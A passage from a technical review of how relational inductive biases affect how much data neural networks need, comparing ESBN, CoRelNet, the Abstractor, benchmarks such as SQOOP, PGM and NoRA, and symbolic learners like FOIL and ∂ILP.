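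In their review, Webb, Frankland and colleagues compare this with young children, who typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples, and with standard networks, which they say need thousands. The table doesn't support "thousands" for this task, since a transformer and a relation network were practically perfect with 40 training problems.

All the networks in the table used a normalisation step between the encoder and the rest of the network. It subtracts the average of the vectors in a problem from each of them and divides by their spread. When a problem has only two pictures, this step largely performs the comparison. The vectors of two identical pictures both become zero, and wherever the vectors of two different pictures differ, the normalised values are exact opposites (apart from a learned scale and shift). Without this step, ESBN never did better than guessing on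 "same or different", and the relation network's accuracy with 15 characters fell from 100% to 53.2%.

The differences are larger on harder tasks. In one, the first row of a puzzle has three characters, the second row has two of the same three, and the network must pick the missing one from four options, so guessing gets 25%. With five characters and 360 training problems, ESBN scored 99.7% and the transformer 32.1%. The relation network scored 35.6% even with all 100 characters and 10,000 problems, and 84.5% with 100,000 problems, almost 280 times as many as ESBN had. Webb, Sinha and Cohen suggest that comparing pairs suits this task poorly because the task involves sets of three.

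Removing characters also reduces the number of possible problems, so these results combine the effects of having fewer characters and fewer problems. A task about patterns such as ABA and ABB helps to separate the two. Cutting the characters from 50 to five reduced the training set only from 10,000 problems to 8,640, but the transformer's accuracy on new characters fell from 97.1% to 67.1%. The drop came mainly from the lack of variety in the characters, which fits the theoretical bound for transformers.

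ESBN also needed few presentations. When trained on all 100 characters, it learned each task within 100 to 200 updates of 32 problems each, or at most 6,400 presentations. The other networks took thousands or tens of thousands of updates on the three harder tasks.

Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe another comparison with children, this time over the course of training. Children slowly learn to hand over one, two, three or four objects on request, then at around the number five they quickly learn to count higher. ESBN showed a similar pattern. A transformer took about the same time to learn each number, and an LSTM took longer with each new number.

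### What the designer has to know

*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoRelNet, which removes ESBN's memory and keeps only the table of similarities. CoRelNet applies a softmax to each row of the table and passes the result to a perceptron. As in the ESBN experiments, the researchers varied the number of characters in training, not only the number of problems. CoRelNet generalised to new characters at least as well as ESBN overall, and on the basic tasks it did so even with an untrained encoder with random weights.

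Counting the possible inputs helps explain why so little training was enough. A hundred characters make a million sequences of three, but if the similarities only record which characters match, there are five possible tables, for AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. The perceptron has to learn what to do with these five, however many characters there are.

The designer has to choose the right kind of similarity in advance. Kerg and colleagues also tried a version that transforms the two objects in a pair with different matrices, so that Rᵢⱼ and Rⱼᵢ can differ. Training could have made the two matrices equal, but it didn't, and accuracy on new characters dropped.

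Similarities that can differ between (a, b) and (b, a) suit a relation such as "greater than". In *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) put 64 random vectors in a fixed order, trained networks on half of the 4,096 pairs and tested them on other pairs. CoRelNet could learn the order with separate matrices but not with symmetric similarities.

Their own design, the Abstractor, brings the bottleneck into a transformer. It replaces the vectors v(xⱼ) of ordinary attention, which describe the other objects, with symbols:

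aᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the symbol sⱼ is a learned vector that identifies object j, for example by its position in the sequence, without describing it. The weights Rᵢⱼ again come from comparing the objects, usually after a softmax. Several heads can compute different relations side by side.

The Abstractor's sorting experiment gives a proper learning curve because it changed only the number of training examples. The task used 48 objects with a fixed order, and each example paired a shuffled sequence of ten objects with the correct sorted order. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on 100 to 3,000 sequences in steps of 100, with ten runs at each size. The Abstractor needed far fewer sequences than a transformer with somewhat more weights. It also needed far fewer than an otherwise identical network with ordinary attention in place of the bottleneck, so the bottleneck itself reduced the number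 of sequences needed.

The transformer could learn the task from 3,000 sequences, and the smallest training set had 100, so the experiment cannot show more than a 30-fold reduction in training data. Even 100 sequences contain a lot of information. Sorting ten different objects gives the order of 45 pairs, so 100 sequences give 4,500 pairs, including repeats, while the 48 objects form only 1,128 different pairs.

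The experiments also relied on designers to separate the objects beforehand. ESBN received each character as a separate picture. In a task about matching pairs, its designers found that normalising each pair separately helped. This marks which pictures belong together without revealing the answer. For the card game SET, Altabaa and colleagues used an encoder they had already trained to recognise the colour, number, pattern and shape on each card.

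### What the bottleneck discards

A task is purely relational if the answer depends only on the relations between the objects, as in sorting. The question "What is the shape of the object closest to the green one?" is not purely relational, because a table of similarities between the objects contains neither "green" nor any shape. A network that passes on only this table cannot answer the question, however many examples it trains on.

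A single number per pair of objects can be too little even when the task involves only relations. In one of Kerg and colleagues' tests, the network had to report both whether two objects had the same colour and whether they had the same shape. CoRelNet, which uses one number per pair, got 47.2% right on new shapes, compared with 89.1% for a transformer and 77.5% for a relation network. One number could in principle encode both facts, for example by adding 1 for a matching colour and 2 for a matching shape, but CoRelNet did not learn to do this.

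On a task about matching the patterns of two rows, the ranking was reversed: CoRelNet scored 97.7%, while the transformer and the relation network performed at chance. The same restriction made one task much easier and another much harder. Battaglia and colleagues had warned that a bias that doesn't match the task would make it harder. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) found that perceptrons with a hand-made relational bottleneck do well when the chosen relations fit the task and may fail when they don't.

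Irrelevant features also cause problems. When Kerg and colleagues added background colours to the shapes, the random encoder no longer worked, because two copies of the same shape could now have different vectors. Training an encoder to ignore the colours was also difficult, and often required a strong penalty.

Most practical tasks need both relations and the objects' own features, and one way to provide both is to add a second path to the model. For school mathematics problems, such as solving 5z + 2 = 9, Altabaa and colleagues placed an Abstractor beside an ordinary transformer encoder and let the output layers draw on both. This model beat a transformer of similar size on all five types of problem. However, they trained on two million examples per type and plotted accuracy over the course of training, so the result is evidence about how many presentations of examples the model needs,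 rather than how many distinct examples.

*Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024) puts ordinary and relational attention heads in the same layer. Brasoveanu and colleagues later used this design for language. *RESOLVE* (2024) instead stores sensory and relational information together in very long vectors, where they interfere less with each other.

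A second path also brings back the overfitting that the bottleneck prevented. When Kerg and colleagues gave the last part of their networks the objects' vectors along with the similarities, accuracy on new characters fell because training could again fit details of the training characters. The largest savings in data, such as ESBN's, come from tasks where the designer can safely discard the details of individual objects.

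### A thousand puzzles and a million copies

Designers can also supply a bias through the training data, as researchers have done since 2025 when training small recursive networks on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A recursive network applies the same few layers repeatedly to improve its answer, much like a recurrent relational network.

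ARC-AGI-2, the newer version of the corpus, has 1,000 training puzzles, but the networks train on many more examples than that. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which expands each puzzle into 1,000 versions by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. This produces a million versions, so one pass over them takes at least a million presentations. Training also shifts the grids at random.

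The copies contain no new rules, but they do reflect a person's knowledge that rotating a grid or swapping its colours leaves the puzzle essentially the same. A designer could have built this knowledge into the network instead.

The network also trains on each demonstration pair as a separate example, including the pairs from the test puzzles, and receives no pairs when it is tested. It would therefore need more training for a new puzzle, rather than solving it on sight.

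*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes much of one tiny recursive model's success to a combination of efficient design, a separate identifier for each puzzle, and heavy computation at test time, rather than to very deep internal reasoning. Heavy augmentation first made the right answer more likely to appear among many attempts, and only later made a single attempt more accurate.

*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compared sets of synthetic examples while keeping the network and training schedule fixed. Examples made to match the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles contributed most to the gains on ARC-AGI-2. With synthetic examples for the older puzzles, the network solved 23.9% of the test puzzles on the first attempt and 46.4% within a thousand attempts. The comparison didn't vary the number of original puzzles, so it doesn't show how few would be enough. A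 program that generates correct new examples of a puzzle must contain the puzzle's rule in some form, so this augmentation supplies far more knowledge than swapping colours does.

Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, took the opposite route and put the knowledge into the input. They trained a graph network separately on each of 75 ARC puzzles, using only the puzzle's two to six pairs of grids. Every tile was an object, connected to its eight neighbours. The network solved nine puzzles, all with local rules such as shifting or reflecting a shape. (A pair of grids is one example but has a label for every tile, so a 10 × 10 grid supplies 100 labels.)

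A harder puzzle required recolouring every connected region of fewer than three tiles. The researchers represented each region as an object, with its colour and size as features, and removed all the connections. The network then learned the rule from four pairs, but the researchers had already supplied most of the solution by choosing these objects and features.

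## Tests on combinations and sizes absent from training

Most benchmarks test a network on new examples of the same kind as its training examples, so the network can score well without having learned the relation the benchmark is meant to measure.

Testing a network on items absent from training can show whether it has learned a relation or memorised examples. Suppose each picture contains two items, each a circle or a square in one of six colours, and the task is to say whether they are the same. There are only 12 kinds of item, so a network could answer correctly for every new picture by memorising the 12 matching pairs (two red circles, two cyan squares and so on) instead of learning what "same" means. If the training pictures contain no cyan squares, the memorised list won't include a pair of them, but a network that has learned the relation can still recognise that they match.

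In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested the relation network on combinations of colour and shape absent from training. They used items from Sort-of-CLEVR, the simple images on which the network had originally done well, and made 12 training sets, each missing one combination. The network learned to answer correctly for the items in training but, on average, did not generalise to the missing item, even after hundreds of thousands of examples.

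### Same or different

Kim and colleagues first tested ordinary convolutional networks on an older set of 23 problems about simple outlines, training nine networks on a million pictures per problem. The networks did consistently worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position, such as whether two shapes touch. In problem 20, one shape is a mirror image of the other, and even the best network's accuracy stayed close to chance. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) reports that people in an earlier study needed about six examples to learn the same problem.

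The 23 problems also differ in the number and size of their shapes, so Kim and colleagues built pictures that could be used for both kinds of question. Each picture contained two small square patterns of black and white pixels. In one task the network had to classify the patterns as identical or different, and in the other as side by side or one above the other. Training used 20 million computer-generated pictures, each shown only once.

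The networks learned the positions almost immediately in every run, but they learned sameness only in some. When the patterns could lie anywhere in an area more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never rose above chance on sameness.

Making the patterns larger did not cause the same difficulty. There are 512 possible patterns of 3 × 3 pixels and about 563 trillion of 7 × 7, far more than 20 million pictures could contain, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suspect that the networks learned templates that subtract one region of the picture from another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each template works for only one relative position, and an area 180 pixels wide allows roughly 45 times as many relative positions as one 30 pixels wide. The researchers call this rote memorisation, though by their account the network has to memorise arrangements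 rather than objects.

The difficulty disappeared when the network received each pattern as a separate image. This fits the relation network's success on "same or different" problems with written characters, where each character was also a separate image, although normalisation helped too. Much of the difficulty seems to be in finding the objects.

Feedforward networks, which have no feedback loops, can learn same–different relations, although *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that researchers have cited these studies to claim that they cannot learn them at all. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a review, describes networks that scored above 95% on four of the sameness problems, including problem 20, after pretraining on photographs and then training on 400,000 pictures. Another group solved many of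 the sameness problems with only 20 training pictures by first converting each picture into a spectrum of its repeating patterns. Two identical shapes leave a clear trace in such a spectrum, so the conversion itself did most of the comparison.

Those successes were on pictures like the ones used in training. When Puebla and Bowers tested convolutional networks in 2022 on pictures that looked quite different, accuracy dropped significantly, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025).

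*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results with a transformer from CLIP, a system pretrained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. The researchers trained the transformer further on one of four kinds of object and tested it on all four. Every training set had 6,400 pictures, and no test object had appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing gets 50%.

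| Trained further on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

All four versions are nearly perfect on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but only the one trained on squiggles learned a relation that generalizes to everything else. These results are medians of five runs, and one squiggle run did substantially worse. The CLIP transformers also reached 80% to 90% on realistic images of solid objects on a table, where two copies of an object can differ in rotation and lighting.

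The coloured shapes show what went wrong in the other cases. In that training set, two objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so the transformer could get every answer right by comparing colours alone. After training on it, the transformer answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape, compared with 2% after training on plain grey shapes. More pairs like those in the coloured set would not have corrected the error, because comparing colours would have given the right answer for those too.

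Ordinary networks can therefore learn a general same–different relation. The narrower finding of Kim and colleagues still holds for networks that start from scratch and have to find the objects themselves. Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed that a convolutional network trained only on their squiggles did no better than guessing. The success also relied on 400 million pictures, so it isn't evidence that networks need little data. Infants generalise the relation from fewer than ten examples, according to the same paper.

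### One partner or thirty-five

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, varied the number of combinations in training while keeping the number of examples fixed. Each picture in their data set, SQOOP, contains five scattered letters and digits, and a sample question is whether there is an A to the left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give 5,040 possible questions.

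In the hardest version, each character has a single partner. If A's partner is B, every training question that starts with A is about A and B, which leaves 144 different questions. Other versions give each character 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners, and a control version has all 35. Every training set has a million examples, so the hardest version has about 6,900 pictures per question and the control about 200. The test uses the pairs missing from training, except in the control, where only the pictures are new.

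The relation network failed to learn the task in every version, including the control, so the experiment does not show how more variety would affect its accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues do not explain the failure. MAC and a neural module network did learn from these data. MAC had needed the fewest questions among the networks that Hudson and Manning compared on CLEVR. A neural module network joins several small networks, or modules, to suit the question. In this version, the modules learn which words of the question to attend to. The table gives the two networks' average accuracy in per cent, where guessing gets 50%.

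| Partners per character | Different questions in training | MAC | Module network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 86.3 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 288 | 90.8 | 97.2 |
| 18 | 2,592 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 35 (control) | 5,040 | over 99 | not tested |

With one partner per character, MAC got 99.8% of its training examples right, so its errors on new pairs did not come from a failure to fit the data. FiLM, which had nearly matched MAC on the full CLEVR set, was only about 65% accurate on new pairs.

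Variety in the training combinations matters because several rules fit a small set equally well. If A appears only with B, a network can ignore the second letter of the question and always look for a B. This works for every training question about A, so more pictures of A and B would not expose the mistake, but the question "Is there an A left of a C?" would. Once A has two partners, the network needs the second letter to answer correctly. Nine of the module network's ten runs were then almost perfect, while the tenth had an error of 26%.

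A network's design can make up for combinations missing from training. Bahdanau and colleagues also connected three modules in a tree, so that one module could find the first character, another could find the second, and the last could compare their positions. This network was almost perfect even when each character had only one partner in training. The same modules connected in a chain did barely better than guessing on new pairs, although they did well on the control version.

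Training didn't reliably find the tree by itself. When the layout was learned, starting with a 10% probability of the tree, the network stayed with the chain in the version with one partner per character and got between 32% and 48% of the test questions wrong. Both layouts fit the training data, so switching to the tree would have done little to reduce the training loss. Chance also affected the results, as 3 of 15 MAC runs learned the general solution from one partner per character, with an error of about 0.5%.

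### Puzzles with some rules left out

SQOOP leaves pairs of objects out of training, but a test can also leave out entire rules. Barrett, Hill and colleagues did this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) with Procedurally Generated Matrices, a computer-generated version of a well-known IQ test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network has to choose the right picture from eight options.

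Each rule in these puzzles consists of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, the rule "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along a row or column. Each puzzle uses one to four of the 29 possible rules. In most puzzles, other attributes vary at random as a distraction.

The training set had 1.2 million puzzles. On an ordinary test, the best network was WReN, which runs a relation network on the eight given pictures together with each candidate answer. It got 62.6% right. A ResNet-50 with the same training got 42.0%, and a network given only the eight candidate answers got 22.4%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

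Barrett and colleagues then trained WReN on restricted sets of puzzles and tested it on what they had left out. In a second series of experiments, they also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as a kind of explanation. The table gives WReN's accuracy in per cent.

| New in the test puzzles | Puzzles of the training kind | Test puzzles | Test puzzles, trained with explanations |
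|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the pictures | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Sizes and shades between the familiar ones | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Sizes and shades beyond the familiar range | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

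The researchers warn that the test sets may differ in difficulty, so comparing columns within a row is safer than comparing rows. WReN could often combine familiar rules in new ways. It did badly when a rule itself was new, even if the rule's parts had appeared in other rules during training, and it did no better than guessing on rules about the colour of shapes.

The explanations, which are extra labels, can greatly improve accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle while barely improving it on puzzles that use a new rule. When rules about the colour of shapes were left out of training, the explanations raised accuracy from 59.1% to 85.2% on puzzles of the training kind, but by only half a percentage point on the held-out puzzles.

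This test is arguably a little unfair. None of the 1.2 million training puzzles had a rule about the colour of shapes. That colour was either constant or random, so it never helped to find the answer, and it was reasonable for a network to learn to ignore it. People would probably not do the same, because they start out expecting that colour might matter. Barrett and colleagues did not report a human score, since people do such puzzles without this kind of training. In informal testing, some practised solvers scored over 80%, while newcomers often could not answer every question.

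### Longer family chains

A network that has learned a rule such as "grandparent" should also be able to apply it as one step in a longer chain. *CLUTRR* (2019) introduced a test of this using short stories about invented families. A program generates a family tree, picks two people, works backwards from their relation to a set of facts that implies it, and turns those facts into sentences. The network reads the story and has to name the relation.

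Suppose Ann's husband is Bob, Bob's son is Carl, Carl's daughter is Dee, and Dee's brother is Eli. To find out how Eli is related to Ann, one can combine the links from left to right with three of the rules listed in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022):

1. A spouse's child is one's child, so Carl is Ann's child.
2. A child's child is a grandchild, so Dee is Ann's grandchild.
3. A grandchild's sibling is a grandchild, so Eli is Ann's grandchild.

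The kinship rules ignore stepchildren and half-siblings. The training stories require chains of at most four steps, while the test stories require up to ten. Longer chains apply the same rules more times, so a network that has only memorised the answers for short chains will fail on the longer ones.

Standard graph networks struggle with the longer chains, according to Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*. Several specialised systems do well. One of the first to come close to a perfect score was the conditional theorem prover, a hybrid that learns logical rules by gradient descent. Edge transformers, which keep a vector for every pair of people instead of every person, also do well, though not quite as well as the best hybrids. (Among language models, those that reason before answering generally do better than others, as *PBEBench* (2025) reports.)

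### When one path is not enough

Das and colleagues argue that the successful methods exploit the fact that the answer in these stories always follows from a single path of relations between the two people. Several of the methods can only combine the links along a path. Das and colleagues' own benchmark, NoRA, has 284 rules about families, schools, work and homes, and many of its questions also depend on facts off the path.

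In one of their examples, the question is how Mary is related to Rome. The story includes these facts:

- John is Mary's child.
- John lives in Rome.
- John and Eve are schoolmates.

The path from Mary to Rome goes through her child John, but it doesn't establish where Mary lives, because a grown-up child may live in a different city. In this world, however, anyone who has a schoolmate is under age, and children who are under age live with their parents. John is Eve's schoolmate, so he is under age and Mary lives with him in Rome. Eve is not on any path between Mary and Rome, so a method that only combines links along paths would never use the fact about her.

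In the story, Mary also has a colleague, Bob, who lives in either Paris or Rome. By another rule, colleagues live in the same city, so Bob must live in Rome, as Mary does. NoRA includes such ambiguous facts to test whether networks can rule out possibilities.

The networks have to learn the rules from examples, which the researchers selected from a pool of about 500,000. Training problems need at most six steps and include at most two off-path facts. Each held-out test goes beyond the training range in one respect. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a network named exactly the right set of relations. When several relations hold between the same two people, one of the two edge transformers keeps a single relation and the other averages them all.

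| Network | Like training | More than six steps | More ambiguity | More back-and-forth along the path | Three or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, one relation per pair | 88.5 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 24.5 | 6.0 |
| Edge transformer, averaged relations | 90.0 | 49.3 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 3.7 |
| Relation-aware transformer, averaged relations | 90.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 54.0 | 2.8 |
| EpiGNN, a graph network for relational reasoning | 52.0 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 15.6 | 0.9 |
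| NBFNet, a graph network that works along paths | 57.6 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 15.3 | 0.9 |

The scores for off-path facts are extremely low, partly because the scoring is strict. A network that answers only "aunt" when the right answer is both "aunt" and "maternal aunt" gets no credit. On a weighted F1 score, which gives partial credit and has a maximum of 1, the edge transformers reach 0.41 and 0.50 on the same test.

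The scores for longer reasoning and for ambiguity are probably inflated. Das and colleagues generated the problems at random, and those with many steps tended to be easier in other ways. When they compared problems that were otherwise similar, accuracy fell from over 80% at four steps to between about 20% and 60% at six. They also found that the networks solved most of the ambiguous problems by shortcuts, without considering the alternatives. OpenAI's o3, a language model since overtaken by much stronger ones, failed all the problems with three off-path facts and seven steps, although it had all the rules in its prompt.

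The difficulty of off-path reasoning varies between benchmarks. On a smaller benchmark with 55 rules about drugs, genes and diseases, a version of EpiGNN got 77.2% right on problems with more off-path facts than in training, compared with 49.5% for the edge transformer. Das and colleagues attribute this to EpiGNN's use of minimums to combine information, which happens to suit these rules.

### More examples or more combinations

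SQOOP kept the number of examples fixed, so its results don't show what effect more examples of the same pairs would have had. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, varied both the number of examples and the number of pairs. They trained small transformers to match one-dimensional pictures, ten pixels long, with captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". They tested the networks on pairs of objects that had appeared in training only on their own.

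Adding kinds of object to the training pairs greatly improved accuracy on the new pairs, but adding pictures of each pair with the objects in other positions had little effect. More kinds of object also mean more pictures, since 15 kinds form 210 ordered pairs and 5 kinds form only 20. But if the number of pictures explained the improvement, the additional positions should have helped too.

On this evidence, these networks mainly need training examples that cover more combinations. Additional data helped little when it repeated familiar combinations, as in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment, or when it did not contradict a wrong rule. Kim and colleagues' 20 million pictures were not enough either, although they contained a huge variety of patterns and positions.

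Training a network on the parts of a problem doesn't guarantee that it will combine them. For a second version of NoRA, Das and colleagues built every test problem by joining pieces of training problems, so the networks had all the necessary pieces in their training data. They still did badly when there were more off-path facts than in training. Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee success either. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), CLIP, after further training on relations between objects, was right for 72% of familiar combinations but only 35% of held-out ones, where guessing gets 20%. Held-out accuracy varied widely between runs.

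A model that must see many of the possible combinations in training is inefficient in a way that the number of examples doesn't measure. With 18 partners per character, SQOOP's training questions cover about half of all possible pairs, and some runs of MAC still got around 2% of the questions about the other pairs wrong. The tree-shaped network needed only one partner per character, but its designers had to know in advance that the task was to find two things and compare their positions.

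## Neural and symbolic learners compared on the same tasks

Symbolic learners need fewer examples for much the same reason as the tree-shaped network did on SQOOP. Someone specifies the form of the rule and the relations it may use, so the learner only has to fill in the rest. When the search is small enough, one can calculate how much this helps.

### Two examples and nine rules

Take the family from Evans and Grefenstette's "grandparent" problem, in which i is the mother of a, a is the father of b and c, and c is the mother of f and g. Suppose a learner knows the relations "mother", "father" and "parent" for this family, and considers only rules of the form

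P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y)

where P is "grandparent" and the learner has to choose Q and R. Cropper and colleagues call this template the chain metarule, and the ILP system Metagol learns by filling in templates of this kind. Three choices for Q and three for R make nine candidate rules.

1. The learner sees the positive example (i, b). The link runs through a mother and then a father, so Q must be "mother" or "parent" and R must be "father" or "parent". Four candidates are left.
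2. It then sees (a, f), where the link runs through a father and then a mother. Now Q must be "father" or "parent" and R must be "mother" or "parent". Of the four candidates, only parent–parent fits.

Two examples can be enough to identify the right rule here, but only six of the 21 possible pairs from the family's seven positive examples do so. The pair (i, b) and (i, c), which both run through a mother and then a father, still leaves four candidate rules.

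The search needed no negative examples, because parent–parent covers every pair that any of the other eight rules covers. It does need one if the learner is also given a broader relation, such as "parent or child of". Four of the 16 candidate rules then fit the same two examples, and the negative example that a is not his own grandparent eliminates the three wrong ones.

The template and the predicates ruled out most of the possible rules. If each of the two conditions could apply any of the three relations to any of X, Y and Z in any order, there would be 351 possible rules instead of nine. Without "parent", the learner would need four rules and at least one example for each, so knowing "parent" saves it two examples.

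### FOIL and Hinton's family trees

Some symbolic learners work without a template. Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, describes an early one, FOIL, which builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts with no conditions, so the rule covers every pair, and keeps adding the condition with the highest gain until the rule covers no negative examples. It then sets aside the positive examples the rule covers and starts another rule for the rest.

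The gain depends on how rare the positive cases are. With p positive and n negative cases, FOIL computes

I = −log₂(p / (p + n))

gain = t × (I before − I after)

where t is the number of positive cases that the rule still covers after the new condition.

For the nine-person family, I starts at 3.53, since 7 of the 81 pairs are positive. The condition parent(X, Z) brings in a third person, so FOIL now counts triples. X is a parent of Z in 72 triples, and X is also a grandparent of Y in 12 of these. I falls to 2.58, all seven positive pairs are still covered, and the gain is 6.6. The condition father(X, Z) would gain 5.5 and mother(X, Z) only 1.1, so FOIL chooses parent(X, Z). Adding parent(Z, Y) then leaves seven triples, all positive, which gives a further gain of 18.1 and completes the rule.

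FOIL usually assumes that any pair missing from the list of positive examples is negative, so listing seven grandparent pairs labels all 81 possible pairs. Its weakness is that it commits to one condition at a time. Sometimes no single condition helps although two together would, so Quinlan gives a very small credit to conditions that introduce a new variable, which allows the search to continue.

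Family trees were also used in an early comparison of the two kinds of learner. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, created an English and an Italian family with 12 people each and the same structure. Every fact about them is a triple, such as (Penelope, has-husband, Christopher). Hinton's network received the first two parts and had to identify every person who could be the third. A single active input unit identified each person but carried no other information about them, so the network had to form its own description of each person during training. For example, one hidden unit might come to represent "old", and another the regularity that husbands and wives are about the same age.

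Quinlan took FOIL's six test problems from the machine-learning literature, including Hinton's family trees. The two systems learn different things, so counting their correct answers can't show which method needs less data. Hinton's network completes facts about 24 particular people, and adding a 25th would require a new input unit and more training. FOIL produces a definition that doesn't name particular people and so applies to any family, but it defines one relation in terms of others, which it needs as input.

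### Rules with adjustable weights

A single wrong label can also make a strict search fail. If (a, f) is mislabeled as a negative example, the learner discards the correct rule, parent–parent, because it covers that pair. The learner has no alternative, because any of the nine rules that covers (a, g) also covers (a, f).

∂ILP, the hybrid that Evans and Grefenstette built, avoids this by never discarding a rule outright. It generates every rule its templates allow. In an older method, each rule has an on/off switch, and the learner searches for a setting of the switches that fits every example. ∂ILP replaces the switches with continuous weights that gradient descent can adjust. It applies the weighted rules to the background facts step by step and compares the results with the labels, using the same loss as an ordinary neural network with a yes-or-no output.

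In a simplified version with the nine candidates, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of "grandparent" for a pair is the total weight of the rules that cover it. At equal weights, each positive pair gets 4/9, because four rules cover it. Parent–parent is the only rule that covers all seven positive pairs, so training raises its weight. If it reaches 0.92 and the others fall to 0.01 each, every positive pair gets 0.95.

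With the wrong label included, equal weights give a total loss of 5.45, of which the six correctly labelled positive pairs contribute 4.87 and the mislabelled one 0.59. Putting most of the weight on parent–parent lowers the total to 3.30, of which the six contribute 0.31 and the mislabelled pair 3.00, so the correct rule is still the better choice. In Evans and Grefenstette's tests, ∂ILP performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the training labels wrong.

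∂ILP needs a lot of memory because it has to work with all its candidate rules at once, so Evans and Grefenstette had to limit it to predicates with at most two arguments. Dong and colleagues could not report a ∂ILP result for testing whether a point in a network has exactly two connections, because ∂ILP needs an auxiliary predicate with three arguments for that task.

### Neural logic machines

Dong and colleagues' own system, the neural logic machine, learns how to combine the built-in operations that make up logical rules, without a list of candidate rules. It stores each predicate as a table of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each ordered choice of distinct objects. For 20 people, a predicate with one argument has 20 entries, one with two arguments has 380, and one with three has 6,840.

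The network has three basic operations:

- Expansion adds a variable. The entry for (X, Z) is copied to every triple that contains X and Z in those positions.
- A small perceptron combines the predicates that apply to the same objects, with the objects in every possible order. All entries of a table share its weights, so it doesn't matter who the people are or how many there are.
- Reduction removes a variable by taking the largest value, which corresponds to "for some Z", or the smallest, which corresponds to "for all Z".

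"Grandparent" takes three layers. The weights in this example are made up. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

1. The first layer computes "parent" as σ(10 × (father + mother) − 5). This is about 0.99 if either is true and about 0.01 if neither is.
2. The second layer works on triples and computes σ(10 × (parent(X, Z) + parent(Z, Y)) − 15), which is close to 1 only if both are true. For X = a and Y = f, it is about 0.99 when Z is c and about 0.01 when Z is b.
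3. The third layer takes the largest value over all Z. For (a, f) that is 0.99, so a is a grandparent of f.

A relation network needed a separate slot for every person Z who might link two others. Taking the largest value over Z avoids this, and the same weights work for a family of any size. However, this method requires a table of triples, which has 970,200 entries for 100 people. Dong and colleagues expect it to be practical only with fewer than about 1,000 objects.

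Neural logic machines, ∂ILP and a memory network were trained on families of 20 people and tested on families of 20 and of 100. A memory network stores the facts and reads them several times before answering. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, calculated separately for cases where the relation holds and cases where it doesn't, then averaged. Always answering "no" would therefore get 50%.

| Relation or property | Memory network, 20 people | Memory network, 100 people | ∂ILP and neural logic machine, both sizes |
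|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 99.9 | 65.2 | 100 |
| Has a sister | 85.5 | 66.4 | 100 |
| Grandparent | 84.7 | 63.7 | 100 |
| Uncle | 85.8 | 64.0 | 100 |
| Maternal great uncle | 98.4 | 81.7 | 100 |

Without the averaging, the memory network's score for "grandparent" in families of 100 is 97.7%, which is high only because very few pairs in a large family are grandparent and grandchild. Dong and colleagues also mention the differentiable neural computer's 81.8% on family relations, but that network had to name the relative, which is harder than saying yes or no about a given pair.

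The perfect scores don't reflect the training runs that failed. The model learned "grandparent" in all ten runs and "uncle" in nine, but "maternal great uncle" in only two. That relation is rare in families of 20, so most labels for it are negative. When the training families had up to 30 people, half of the runs succeeded.

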